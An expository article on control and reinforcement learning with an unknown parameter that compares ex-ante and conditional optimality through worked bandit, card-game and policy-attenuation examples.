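# Ex-ante and conditional optimality in control with unknown parameters

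## Controlling a system with unknown parameters

Control theory studies how to steer a system over time by acting on it and observing the results. In the simplest textbook problems, the controller knows exactly how the system responds to each action and can calculate the best course. In practice, some feature of the system is usually unknown. Carruth, Eggl and colleagues (2024), in *Almost Optimal Agnostic Control of Unknown Linear Dynamics*, give the example of a pilot who has to land an airplane that has suddenly lost a wing. Baradel, Bouchard and Dang (2017), in *Optimal control under uncertainty and Bayesian parameters adjustments*, consider a trader who does not know how far an order will move the market and can find out only by placing orders.

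A Bayesian treatment of a control problem with unknown parameters starts with a probability distribution over those parameters and updates it as evidence comes in. One can judge a plan at the outset, by its expected total reward, or at any later point, by its expected reward from then on under the updated beliefs. A plan that is best by the first criterion is not obviously best by the second.

### The system and its hidden parameter

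At each step t from 1 to T, the agent observes the system's state, takes an action and collects a reward, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. (Engineers tend to minimise costs rather than maximise rewards, which only flips the signs.) When the agent knows these probabilities, and the past affects them only through the current state, the problem is a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning. The agent's history, h_t, is everything it has observed and done before choosing its action at step t. A policy, π, is a rule that fixes what the agent does after each possible history.

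Suppose now that the rewards or the dynamics also depend on a hidden parameter θ, which the agent never observes directly. In *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025), θ is drawn at random once, before play begins, and then stays fixed. *VariBAD* (2019), a paper on training neural networks for such tasks, explicitly distinguishes this problem from the wider class in which something hidden changes while the agent acts. Because θ is fixed, whatever the agent learns about it at one step still holds at every later step.

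The model that Carruth and colleagues analyse is about as simple as a control problem of this kind can be. A particle sits on a line at position q, and the agent pushes it with force u while random noise dW jostles it:

$$dq = (aq + u)\,dt + dW$$

The cost per unit of time is q² + u², so it increases with both distance from the origin and effort. The unknown parameter is a. If a is large and positive, the particle moves away from the origin unless the agent pushes it back. An agent who knew a would push in proportion to the distance, using a short formula to calculate the proportionality factor from a and the time remaining. Without knowing a, the agent has to infer how hard to push from the particle's movements.

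A still smaller problem raises most of the same issues and needs only arithmetic. In each of two rounds, the agent either plays a machine or takes a safe option. The machine pays 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. The parameter θ is the same in both rounds and is equally likely beforehand to be 0.8 or 0.2. The safe option always pays 0.55. The agent sees the machine's payout in a round only if it plays the machine in that round.

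This is a simple case of the two-armed bandit problem. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the problem to a 1933 paper by the biostatistician Thompson, who wanted to assign patients to treatments while still learning which treatment was better. Whittle recalled that it drained Allied analysts during the Second World War, and Richard Bellman called it the two-machine problem in 1956. When one of the two returns is already known, as here, the problem becomes a "one-armed bandit", which *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits* (Berry and Fristedt, 1979) solves for a broad class of payoff schedules.

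### Prior and posterior

The prior, p(θ), is the agent's probability distribution over θ before any observation. The posterior, p(θ | h), is the distribution after conditioning on the history h. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$p(\theta \mid h) = \frac{p(\theta)\,P(h \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(\theta')\,P(h \mid \theta')}$$

Here P(h | θ) is the probability of the observed outcomes if θ is the true value, given the actions the agent took. The agent's choices provide no evidence about θ, since it made them without knowing θ, and their probabilities cancel from the numerator and denominator.

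If the agent plays the machine and wins, the probability that the machine is the good one rises from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The probability of a win on the next play is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After a loss, the same calculations give 0.2 and 0.32. Taking the safe option leaves both probabilities at 0.5.

The rule can be applied one observation at a time, with each posterior serving as the next prior. Baradel and colleagues therefore treat the posterior as one more state variable, which jumps when the effect of an action becomes visible and otherwise stays constant. The observed state and the posterior together form the belief state. Because a posterior is a whole distribution, the belief state can be large, but sometimes a few numbers are enough to describe it. In the particle problem, Carruth and colleagues argue, the prior and two running totals computed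 from the particle's path and the agent's pushes determine the posterior. For a given prior, the best policy is then a function of four numbers (position, time and the two totals) rather than of the entire path. Their proof that this policy is optimal assumes that a certain differential equation has a well-behaved solution, an assumption their simulations support. For the machine, the belief state consists of the round number and the probability that the machine is good.

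### Two scores for one policy

The ex-ante value of a policy is its expected total reward, averaged over the prior and over chance events in the system:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_1 + \dots + r_T \mid \theta, \pi\,\big]\Big]$$

The inner expectation deals with luck at a given θ, and the outer one with ignorance of θ. The conditional value is the expected reward still to come once the agent has reached a history h_t, with θ weighted by the posterior:

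$$V^{\pi}(h_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid h_t)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t + \dots + r_T \mid \theta, h_t, \pi\,\big]\Big]$$

J and V are equal before the first observation. After that they differ, because J ranks complete policies once, while V ranks ways of continuing from the agent's current situation. The course notes *Dealing with observations* (2026) call these two points of view "ex ante" and "interim". For the interim view, they suggest treating the decision maker at each possible observation as a separate agent with its own small problem.

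Both can be applied to the machine. The agent has six distinct deterministic policies. If it takes the safe option first, it learns nothing, and it can then take the safe option again (1.10 in total) or play the machine (1.05). If it plays the machine first, its policy must specify what to do after a win and what to do after a loss. Always playing again is worth 1.00, and always switching to the safe option is worth 1.05. Playing again only after a loss is worth 0.935. Playing again only after a win is worth 1.115, the highest ex-ante value of the six.

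The conditional standard gives the same policy, working backward from the last decision. After a win, the machine's expected payoff is 0.68, compared with 0.55 for the safe option, so the agent should keep playing. After a loss it is 0.32, so the agent should switch to the safe option. Given these later choices, starting with the machine has a total expected payoff of 1.115, compared with 1.10 for starting safe, so the agent should start with the machine. The two standards agree because this example meets certain conditions.

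### Policies that use more or less of what the agent sees

Much of the literature on unknown parameters compares policies that differ in how much information they use. At one extreme is the oracle policy, which would be best if the agent knew θ. It plays twice if the machine is good, for an expected total of 1.60, and takes the safe option twice if the machine is bad, for 1.10, so its average is 1.35. An agent that doesn't know θ can't follow this policy, but the policy's value is an upper bound on what the agent can expect. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) observes that such an agent will tend to fall short of this bound even when it acts as well as possible, because it uses some of its actions to learn about θ.

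A committed policy is the other extreme. The agent fixes its actions at the start, and later observations cannot change them. Control engineers call this open-loop control. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as requiring the action at each step to be the same for every possible history. The machine has four such plans, and the best is to take the safe option twice, which has a value of 1.10.

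A state-feedback policy depends only on the time and the current state, not on how that state was reached. Ignoring the past loses nothing in an ordinary Markov decision process, because the current state contains all the relevant information. When θ is hidden, it can lose a good deal, because the past also carries evidence about θ. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, still consider only state-feedback policies because these are easier to compute, analyse and deploy, but they acknowledge that policies with memory can in principle do better. The loss depends partly on how the modeller defines the state. In the machine problem the only state is the round number, so a state-feedback policy is a committed policy and earns at most 1.10. If the state also included the last payout, a state-feedback policy could reach 1.115.

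The re-planner does use its observations, in a particular and limited way. The lecture notes *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009) set out the recipe under the name open-loop feedback control:

1. From the history so far, compute the current probability distribution over whatever is unknown.
2. Find the best fixed sequence of actions for all the remaining steps.
3. Carry out only the first action, observe the result, and start again.

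What goes missing is in the second step. *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) describes it exactly: the calculation puts the current posterior in place of every future one, as if the agent would never learn anything more. (A cruder relative, certainty-equivalent control, goes further and puts a single best estimate in place of the whole distribution.)

At the first step, the re-planner compares an expected 0.50 from the machine with a sure 0.55 and plans to take the safe option twice. Taking it once reveals nothing about the machine, so the re-planner makes the same comparison and takes the safe option again, for a total value of 1.10. The lecture notes cite a proof that a re-planner never does worse on average than the best committed plan, and here it does equally well. It would have responded correctly to a win on the machine, but it never plays the machine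 and so never sees one.

The fully adaptive policy is the history-dependent policy with the highest ex-ante value. The literature also calls it Bayes-adaptive or Bayes-optimal. One finds it by working backwards over belief states. Write s for the state and b for the posterior, and let V_t(s, b) be the most the agent can expect from step t onwards. Then

$$V_t(s,b) = \max_a \sum_{r,\,s'} P(r, s' \mid s, b, a)\,\big[\,r + V_{t+1}(s', b')\,\big]$$

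where P averages over θ with the weights in b, b′ is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives after the agent sees r and s′, and V is zero once the last step is over. A version of this equation with discounted future rewards appears in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). What an action will teach enters through b′, and nowhere else.

Playing the machine first brings an expected 0.50. The second round then brings an expected 0.68 after a win and 0.55 after a loss. These outcomes are equally likely, so the second round adds 0.615 on average, for a total of 1.115. The agent gives up 0.05 in the first round to gain 0.065 in the second. Berry and Fristedt showed that, for the payoff schedules they treat, an agent who has once chosen the known option should keep choosing it, so any trial of the machine has to come first.

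Larger problems are much harder to solve exactly. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), traces this line of work back to research on "dual control" in the early 1960s. By its count, if every state can follow every other, an agent in a system with ten states can reach ten billion belief states at step ten. This growth is the main reason for settling for a re-planner or a memoryless rule. Jacko thinks the difficulty is overstated for the two-armed problem, where exact solutions are feasible for much larger instances than most researchers assume.

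### When the result is visible anyway

Suppose the problem is the same, except that a screen shows the machine's result in every round, whether or not the agent plays. The agent can now take the safe 0.55 in the first round and still learn about the machine. In the second round it plays the machine if the screen showed a win and stays safe if not, which earns 0.615 as before. The total is 1.165. This is 0.05 more than the fully adaptive policy earns in the original problem, because that policy gave up 0.05 in the first round to get the same information. The re-planner also earns 1.165 here. It still ignores future learning when it plans, but it sees the machine's result whatever it does, so it only has to act on its current posterior.

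| Policy | Value if θ = 0.8 | Value if θ = 0.2 | Ex-ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.60 | 1.10 | 1.35 |
| Best committed plan | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Re-planner | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Fully adaptive | 1.55 | 0.68 | 1.115 |
| Posterior-based play, result always visible | 1.30 | 1.03 | 1.165 |

Regret is the reward a policy loses relative to the oracle at a given θ. The fully adaptive policy has a regret of 0.05 if the machine is good and 0.42 if it is bad, while the committed plan has a regret of 0.50 and zero, respectively. Averaged over the prior, regret is 0.235 for the adaptive policy and 0.25 for the committed plan, so the adaptive policy wins by the same 0.015 as before. Su and Petrik point out that maximising average reward and minimising average regret always select the same policy, because the oracle's average reward does not depend on what the agent does. In the cases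 where the machine is bad, however, the adaptive policy does worse than the committed plan, which never experiments.

Other researchers compare the agent with the best fixed sequence of actions or with the best policy with full memory. Maynard-Zhang and colleagues review this practice and conclude that "there is no universal choice of benchmark" for problems of this kind. Choosing between the ex-ante and the conditional standard is a separate matter, and in the machine problem it made no difference to what the agent should do. When, in general, is the same behaviour optimal under both standards, and when it is not, which standard should be used to judge the agent?

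## When the best plan and the best action after each observation agree

The question is easiest to settle when the agent acts only once. The agent observes x, whose probability P(x | θ) depends on the hidden parameter θ, then takes an action a and receives a reward r(x, a, θ). A policy π is then a function that assigns an action to every possible observation. The agent can choose the policy with the highest ex-ante value before observing x, or wait for x and choose the action with the highest conditional value.

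### One observation and one action

Aditya Mahajan's course notes give the theorem that connects the two, in the chapter *Dealing with observations*. Mahajan works with costs. For rewards, the theorem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,\pi(x),\theta)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,a,\theta)\mid x\big]\Big]$$

The maximum on the left is over all functions from observations to actions. The right side solves a much smaller maximisation for each observation, then averages the results, weighted by how likely each observation is. A policy that combines these separately chosen actions achieves the maximum on the left.

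The proof, for finitely many observations and actions, starts by regrouping a sum. The joint probability of θ and x factors in two ways, as p(θ)P(x | θ) and as P(x)p(θ | x). Write q(x, a) for the posterior expected reward of action a after x. Then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\sum_x P(x\mid\theta)\,r(x,\pi(x),\theta)=\sum_x P(x)\,q(x,\pi(x))$$

Recitation notes from MIT OpenCourseWare do the same thing for statistical estimation, by reversing the order of two integrals.

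For each observation x, the action π takes has a posterior expected reward of at most max_a q(x, a). Multiplying this bound by P(x) and summing over x shows that no policy can have an ex-ante value above Σ_x P(x) max_a q(x, a).

Let π° take a maximising action after every x, breaking ties arbitrarily. The agent is allowed to use π° because it is a function from observations to actions. Its value equals the bound, which completes the proof.

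The best plan and the best action after each observation agree because the ex-ante value is a sum with one term per observation. The action planned for observation x appears only in the term for x, so improving one term can't make another worse.

Mahajan's example is a card game with four cards, numbered 1 to 4. The dealer deals one card to himself and one to a gambler, who looks at his own card and then folds or challenges. Folding pays $0, and challenging wins $1 if the gambler's card is higher than the dealer's and loses $1 if it is lower. The dealer's card corresponds to the unknown parameter θ.

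| Gambler's card | Expected gain from challenging | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Fold |
| 2 | −1/3 | Fold |
| 3 | 1/3 | Challenge |
| 4 | 1 | Challenge |

With a 2, for example, the gambler beats a dealer holding the 1 and loses to the 3 and the 4, so the expected payoff is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3. Each card is equally likely, so the value of playing this way is (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1)/4 = 1/3.

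One can also score the policy before the deal. The gambler challenges in six of the twelve equally likely deals, winning five and losing one, for an average of 4/12. Finding the best policy this way would require scoring all sixteen ways of assigning "fold" or "challenge" to the four cards. Four separate comparisons are enough because the effect of the choice for each card doesn't depend on the other choices. For example, also challenging with a 2 would lower the average by 1/12, whatever the gambler does with the other three cards. With twenty cards, one would make twenty comparisons instead of scoring more than a million policies.

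### Observations that never occur

Conversely, a policy with the highest possible ex-ante value also takes the best action after each observation, except possibly after observations with probability zero. Suppose that after some observation x₀ a policy takes an action that is worse than the best one by δ. Correcting that action would raise the policy's ex-ante value by P(x₀)δ. This gain is positive unless x₀ has probability zero, so only in that case can the original policy be ex-ante optimal.

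An ex-ante optimal policy must therefore be conditionally optimal after every observation of positive probability, but it may do anything after an observation of zero probability. If the gambler's written instructions had a line for a fifth card that isn't in the deck, "challenge" and "fold" would serve equally well. The gambler couldn't use Bayes' rule to choose between them, because it would require dividing zero by zero.

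When the observation is a continuous quantity such as a temperature, every exact reading has probability zero. The converse then allows a best plan to choose wrong actions on any set of readings whose total probability is zero. The theorem itself also needs extra conditions, because there may be no best action after a given reading, only a sequence of better and better ones, and a rule built from uncountably many separate choices can be so irregular that its expected reward isn't defined. Mahajan restricts the proof to finite sets for this reason and refers to "measurable selection theorems" for conditions that rule the problem out.

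### Many steps

When the agent acts repeatedly, its action now affects what it will observe and know later. The history h_t takes the place of the single observation, and the argument runs backward from the last step. Let V*_t(h_t) be the most the agent can expect from step t onwards. It is zero after the last step, and before that

$$V^*_t(h_t)=\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t+V^*_{t+1}(h_{t+1})\mid h_t,a\,\big]$$

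To check that this recursion really gives the maximum, take any policy π and suppose that its conditional value never exceeds V* from step t + 1 onwards. Then

$$\begin{aligned}V^\pi(h_t)&=\mathbb{E}\big[r_t+V^\pi(h_{t+1})\mid h_t,\pi(h_t)\big]\\&\le\mathbb{E}\big[r_t+V^*_{t+1}(h_{t+1})\mid h_t,\pi(h_t)\big]\\&\le V^*_t(h_t)\end{aligned}$$

The first line splits the remaining reward into the present reward and the later reward. The second replaces the policy's later behaviour with the best later behaviour. The third holds because π(h_t) is only one of the actions available. Since the claim is true after the last step, when both sides are zero, it is true at every earlier step. A policy that takes a maximising action at every history turns both inequalities into equalities. Averaging over the first observation gives the ex-ante value, so this policy also maximises J over all policies. Mahajan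 calls this result the comparison principle in a later chapter titled *Introduction*.

A plan chosen for its ex-ante value is therefore still the best one at every later point it reaches with positive probability. This property is called time consistency.

With several steps, a history can also have probability zero because the agent's own policy avoids it. In the two-round machine problem, the best policy plays the machine first, so the history "took the safe option in round one" never arises. Suppose the policy also included an instruction to play the machine in round two after that history. Its ex-ante value would stay at 1.115, but an agent who took the safe option first by mistake would then earn an expected 0.50 in round two instead of 0.55. The posterior after this history is well defined, unlike the one for the missing fifth card, and is still 0.5. The policy with this instruction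 is therefore still ex-ante optimal, but it is not conditionally optimal. Mahajan's chapter states that a policy is optimal "if and only if" it takes a maximising action at each history. For ex-ante optimality, the "only if" half holds only for histories that the policy can reach.

The technical problems also arise in continuous time, where they are harder to solve. In the trading model of Baradel and colleagues, a trader can base decisions only on what the controlled process has revealed, so the set of permitted policies depends on where the process starts. The usual selection theorems don't apply. Baradel and colleagues proved one half of their dynamic programming result with a conditioning argument like the one above, and the other half by solving discrete-time versions and letting the time step shrink to zero.

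### From histories to belief states

Histories get longer with every step, so a recursion over them soon becomes unmanageable. A shorter summary can replace the history if it determines the expected immediate reward of each action and the probabilities of its own next value. Mahajan calls such a summary an "information state". The belief state, which consists of the observed state s and the posterior b, meets both conditions. Over belief states, the recursion becomes the belief-state Bellman equation, which is the equation for V_t(s, b) given earlier for the fully adaptive policy. Two histories that lead to the same s and b have the same expected rewards and the same probabilities of reaching each next belief state. If histories with the same belief state have equal values at step t + 1, they also have equal values at step t, so V_t(s, b) equals V*_t(h_t) for every history h_t that leads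 to s and b.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, the posterior update uses only the transition from s to s′. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses the reward. In the machine problem, the update must include the reward because the payouts are the only evidence.

State and time alone are not enough when θ is hidden, as the state-feedback policies for the machine showed. *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper on monitoring online experiments, describes the unknown parameter as a confounding variable that typically destroys the Markov property. Adding the posterior to the state restores this property. According to a principle due to the statistician David Blackwell, a decision maker loses nothing by ignoring data that, given what it already uses, are independent of everything that affects the reward.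 The rest of the history meets this condition given both s and b, so nothing more is needed. It doesn't meet the condition given s alone, because it still contains evidence about θ.

The belief-state Bellman equation also shows where the value of learning comes from. If b is the probability that the machine is good, the best expected reward in round two is

$$V_2(b)=\max(0.55,\ 0.2+0.6\,b)$$

This function is flat up to about b = 0.58 and then rises. Mahajan proves that value functions in finite problems generally consist of straight pieces like these, which bend upward when the values are rewards. Because of the bend, spreading the belief out raises the average value. The agent gains 0.065 from seeing one result because its belief moves from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, which lie on opposite sides of the bend.

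*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) raises an objection to using belief states here: planning with them requires perfect knowledge of the system's dynamics, which a learning agent lacks by definition. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) answers this objection for an agent with a prior by treating the unknown dynamics as a hidden part of a larger system. The prior supplies all the probabilities needed to plan in that larger system. The objection still applies to an agent that has no prior, or whose prior gives no weight to the true dynamics. Guez and colleagues call their solution the best course of action *relative to* the agent's prior.

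The algorithm of Guez and colleagues makes practical use of the agreement theorem. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues consider it unnecessarily hard to compute an action for every conceivable posterior in advance. An agent can instead plan forward from its current history, as the conditional standard suggests, and still follow the ex-ante optimal policy. Guez and colleagues do this by simulating many possible futures. They draw one value of θ from the current posterior at the start of each simulation and keep it to the end, without updating beliefs. Because the simulated actions depend only on the simulated history, the runs that pass through any given history contain each θ in the proportions that Bayes' rule would give there. The first step of the one-observation proof regroups the joint probabilities in the same way. They prove that the estimated values converge to the optimal ones, up to a chosen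 precision, as the number of simulations grows. On a benchmark maze, their algorithm collected an average total reward of 965, compared with 818 for the best earlier result they list.

### Normal form and extensive form

Decision theorists named these two methods long before reinforcement learning existed. In *normal form*, the decision maker lists every complete plan and picks the one with the highest expected utility. In *extensive form*, the decision maker starts at the end of the decision tree, replaces each final choice with the expected utility of its best option, and works back to the beginning. Listing the machine's six policies was a normal-form analysis, and calculating backward from the last decision was an extensive-form one. The classic treatment is Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000), which opens with a chapter on "the two basic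 modes of analysis".

Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, cite that book for the equivalence of the two forms under expected utility, and then ask what happens to it under other rules of choice. They call a rule *subtree perfect* if solving the whole tree and then looking at one branch gives the same answer as solving that branch by itself. For rules that compare plans by their payoffs in each possible state of the world, they find three conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient:

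- Plans that pay the same in every state still possible are equally acceptable.
- The rule's choices come from a complete ranking, with ties allowed.
- Payoffs in branches that can no longer occur make no difference to the choice.

Maximising expected utility meets all of these, provided that every chance event in the tree has positive probability.

Agreement can fail under a cautious rule that doesn't rank every pair of plans. Suppose the decision maker rejects a plan only if another available plan yields at least as much in every state and more in some. There are two states, and plans X, Y and Z yield (1, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 1). The rule ranks Z above X but doesn't rank Y against either. If Z is available only at the start, X is unacceptable then but becomes acceptable once the decision maker has passed up Z.

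In *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees* (2012), Huntley and Troffaes call subtree perfectness "tremendously helpful when something unexpected happens", because the decision maker can solve the remaining problem without going back to the original one. This applies to the agent who takes the safe option first by mistake.

### What the proof assumes

The same prior must be used to score the policy and to compute the posterior, though this does not ensure that the prior is a good one. If the priors differ, P(x)p(θ | x) no longer equals the p(θ)P(x | θ) in the ex-ante value, and the regrouping step fails. Suppose the agent in the machine problem assigns a prior probability of 0.4 to the machine being good. It values playing the machine first at 1.028, so it takes the safe option twice instead. An evaluator whose prior is 0.5 scores this policy at 1.10, when 1.115 was possible.

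Regrouping also requires an objective that is linear in probabilities, so that the overall score is a weighted average of the scores after each observation. The variance of the reward, however, is the average of the variances after each observation plus the variance of the conditional means, and this second term depends jointly on the actions taken after different observations. A penalty for risk can therefore make the best plan disagree with the best action after each observation, as can scoring a policy by its worst case over several priors.

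The term-by-term comparison requires that the policy affect rewards only through the actions the agent takes. Those actions may change the system in any way, because q and V* already condition on them. The proof excludes effects of the plan itself. Suppose a dealer reads the gambler's rule beforehand and pays a $1 bonus on every 4 if the rule is to challenge with a 2. Adopting that rule loses $1/12 on average and gains $1/4 from the bonus, so it is better ex ante, but a gambler who has drawn a 2 would still do better to fold.

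The first line of the many-step argument splits V^π(h_t) into the present reward and the value at the next history. This is valid because the agent has perfect memory, so h_{t+1} contains everything in h_t. If the agent forgets, several different pasts can lead to the same later decision point, and the recursion no longer applies in this form.

The second line of that argument accounts for future learning, since it evaluates the next step at the history, and so the posterior, that the agent will have by then. Milz, Shapiro and Zhou (2026), in *Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning*, study what they call a Bayesian Bellman equation, but like the re-planner they hold the posterior fixed while solving it. This can reduce the agent's reward even when, as in their model, the data don't depend on the agent's actions. Suppose a screen shows every result in the machine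 problem, and the agent can lock in 0.56 per round at the start. With its posterior held fixed, the agent values locking in at 1.12 and not locking in at 1.10, so it locks in, although waiting for the screen would have earned 1.165. The loss should fade as data accumulate and there is less left to learn. Milz and colleagues prove that their value function converges to the true one if the model is correctly specified and the data can identify the parameter.

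The last step of the one-observation proof combines the separately chosen actions into a policy, which the agent must be free to use. Suppose a rule requires the gambler to take the same action with a 2 as with a 3. Folding on both or challenging on both is worth 1/4, instead of the 1/3 available without the rule, and either choice is wrong for one of the two cards by the conditional standard. A state-feedback policy is similarly restricted, because it must prescribe the same action when different histories lead to the same state.

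## Choosing one rule for every parameter value

An agent that can't use its whole history has to take the same action in situations that call for different ones, like the gambler whose rule treated the 2 and the 3 alike. In the simplest case, the agent observes nothing and acts once, so it has to take the same action for every value of θ.

### Averaging the objective, not the actions

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied a policymaker who is unsure how strongly the economy will respond to a policy. In a small version of the problem, the policymaker chooses u, the outcome is θu, and the target is 1. The loss is (θu − 1)², and θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The expected loss is

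$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta u-1)^2\big]=1-2u\,\mathbb{E}[\theta]+u^2\,\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]$$

which is smallest at u = E[θ]/E[θ²] = 1/1.25 = 0.8.

A policymaker who assumed θ equaled its mean would choose u = 1 instead. One who knew θ would choose 1/θ, which is either 2 or 0.67, and the average of these two actions is 1.33.

| Rule | Action | Loss if θ = 0.5 | Loss if θ = 1.5 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
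| Minimise the average loss | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Plug in the mean of θ | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average the oracle actions | 1.33 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

A plain average of the oracle actions does so badly because it ignores how the loss depends on θ. The loss equals θ²(u − 1/θ)², so the loss from missing the oracle's action by a given distance is nine times as large when θ is 1.5 as when it is 0.5. The best action is still an average of the two oracle actions, but with weights proportional to θ²: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.8.

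Since E[θ²] is the squared mean plus the variance, the best action shrinks as uncertainty about θ grows. Economists call this attenuation. (An investor who doesn't know a stock's average return has to solve a similar condition.)

Attenuation depends on where the uncertainty enters. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) discusses Brainard's result alongside an older theorem of Simon and Theil, under which a decision maker with a linear model and a quadratic loss can replace additive unknowns with their means. If the outcome were θ + u, for example, missing the best action by a given amount would add the same loss at every θ, and all three rules in the table would choose u = 0. Brainard's result also requires θ to be independent of other disturbances. Suppose a shock adds 1 to the outcome θu when θ is 0.5 and subtracts 1 when θ is 1.5. The best action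 is then 1.2, which is larger than the plug-in action of 1.

How much this matters in practice depends on how uncertain the effects are. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) compares the plug-in rule with a "cautious rule", the Bayes-optimal rule for a diffuse prior, in an application to monetary policy. The uncertainty was large enough that the cautious rule prescribed a noticeably weaker response than the plug-in rule, but often small enough to still justify decisive action. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to whole policy paths and to policymakers who revise their actions as they learn about the parameters.

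### One policy for several models

An agent that acts repeatedly and observes a state needs a rule for every state. Published models of the same disease often disagree, so Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021), in *Multi-model Markov decision processes*, looked for a single treatment policy that does well on average across them. A multi-model Markov decision process is a weighted set of ordinary Markov decision processes, each with its own rewards and transition probabilities. If the weights form a prior over θ, a policy's weighted value is its ex-ante value J. The goal is to maximise J over state-feedback policies only.

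Using one rule for every parameter value is attractive because it is simple. In the case study by Steimle and colleagues on managing blood pressure and cholesterol, the resulting policy is no more complex than one based on a single risk model. There can also be physical reasons to avoid history-dependent policies. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) mentions robots whose hardware can't support them.

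A state-feedback policy can earn far less than a policy with memory. Suppose there are n equally likely models, and the agent starts in a different state under each one. Every starting state leads to the same second state, where the agent earns 1 if it names the correct model. An agent that remembers its starting state always earns 1, while a state-feedback policy earns 1/n on average. The ratio is n, which can be arbitrarily large. The paper on budgeted uncertainty reports a similar result for a related worst-case problem, in which no constant bounds the gap between the two kinds of policy.

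### How much each model should count

To find the best action at a given state, one has to know how much weight each model deserves there. Let Q_t(s, a, θ) be the expected reward from step t onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy π, when θ is the true parameter. The policy's choice at state s and step t affects only the runs that are in s at that step. How often this happens under each θ depends on the policy's earlier choices alone. The part of J that the choice of a can affect is therefore

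$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,P(s_t=s\mid\theta,\pi)\;Q_t(s,a,\theta)$$

Each model's weight is its prior probability times the probability that the policy reaches the state under that model. Dividing these weights by their sum gives P(θ | s_t = s, π), the posterior given the state alone, and doesn't change which action is best.

This posterior depends on the policy, unlike the posterior given the full history. An agent that sees only the state has to consider all the histories that could have led to that state, and its policy determines how likely each one is.

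In the machine problem, let the state be the round number together with the agent's winnings so far, and suppose the policy plays the machine in round one. Having winnings of 1 in round two then has a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 under the good machine and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 under the bad one. Playing again from there adds 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.34 to the ex-ante value, while the safe option adds 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. With winnings of 0, the weights are reversed, so playing again adds only 0.16 and the safe option still adds 0.275. The best state-feedback policy therefore plays again after a win and takes the safe option after a loss. It earns 0.50 + 0.34 + 0.275 = 1.115, as much as the fully adaptive policy, because the agent can tell from its winnings of 0, 0.55 or 1 what happened in round one.

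Using the prior weights at every state loses this advantage. Both machines are then weighted equally even after a win, so playing again seems to be worth only 0.50, and the policy would switch to the safe option. Trying the machine once and then switching is worth 1.05 in total, so the policy takes the safe option twice and earns 1.10. Su and Petrik identify this error in Weight-Select-Update (WSU), an earlier algorithm by Steimle and colleagues. WSU works backward from the last step and always weights the models by their prior probabilities, although being in a particular state is evidence about which model is true.

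### Why working backward fails

Correcting the weights creates a new difficulty because the probability of reaching a state depends on earlier decisions, which an algorithm working backward hasn't made yet. This doesn't matter in an ordinary Markov decision process. By Bellman's principle, the rest of an optimal policy must be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached, and the best continuation from that state is the same however the agent got there.

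Suppose that in round two of the machine problem, the agent sees only whether the previous round paid anything, so it can't distinguish a win from a safe payout. If the agent played the machine first, a payout means that it won, so it should play again. If it took the safe option first, it has learned nothing about the machine, so it should take the safe option again. The best action in the "paid" state therefore depends on the round-one action.

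| Round one | Round two, if round one paid | Ex-ante value |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Machine | 1.115 |
| Machine | Safe | 1.05 |
| Safe | Machine | 1.05 |
| Safe | Safe | 1.10 |

In each case the agent takes the safe option after a round with no reward. Changing only one of the decisions in "safe, safe" lowers the value to 1.05, but changing both raises it to 1.115.

This weakens the link between the ex-ante and conditional standards. A state-feedback policy with the highest ex-ante value must still take the best action at each state it reaches with positive probability, given the posterior at that state and the rest of the policy. But "safe, safe" also passes this test and isn't the best policy. With full memory, one could find its flaw by checking what it does after a win, even though it never produces one. Here a win and a safe payout lead to the same state, so the policy must do the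 same thing after both.

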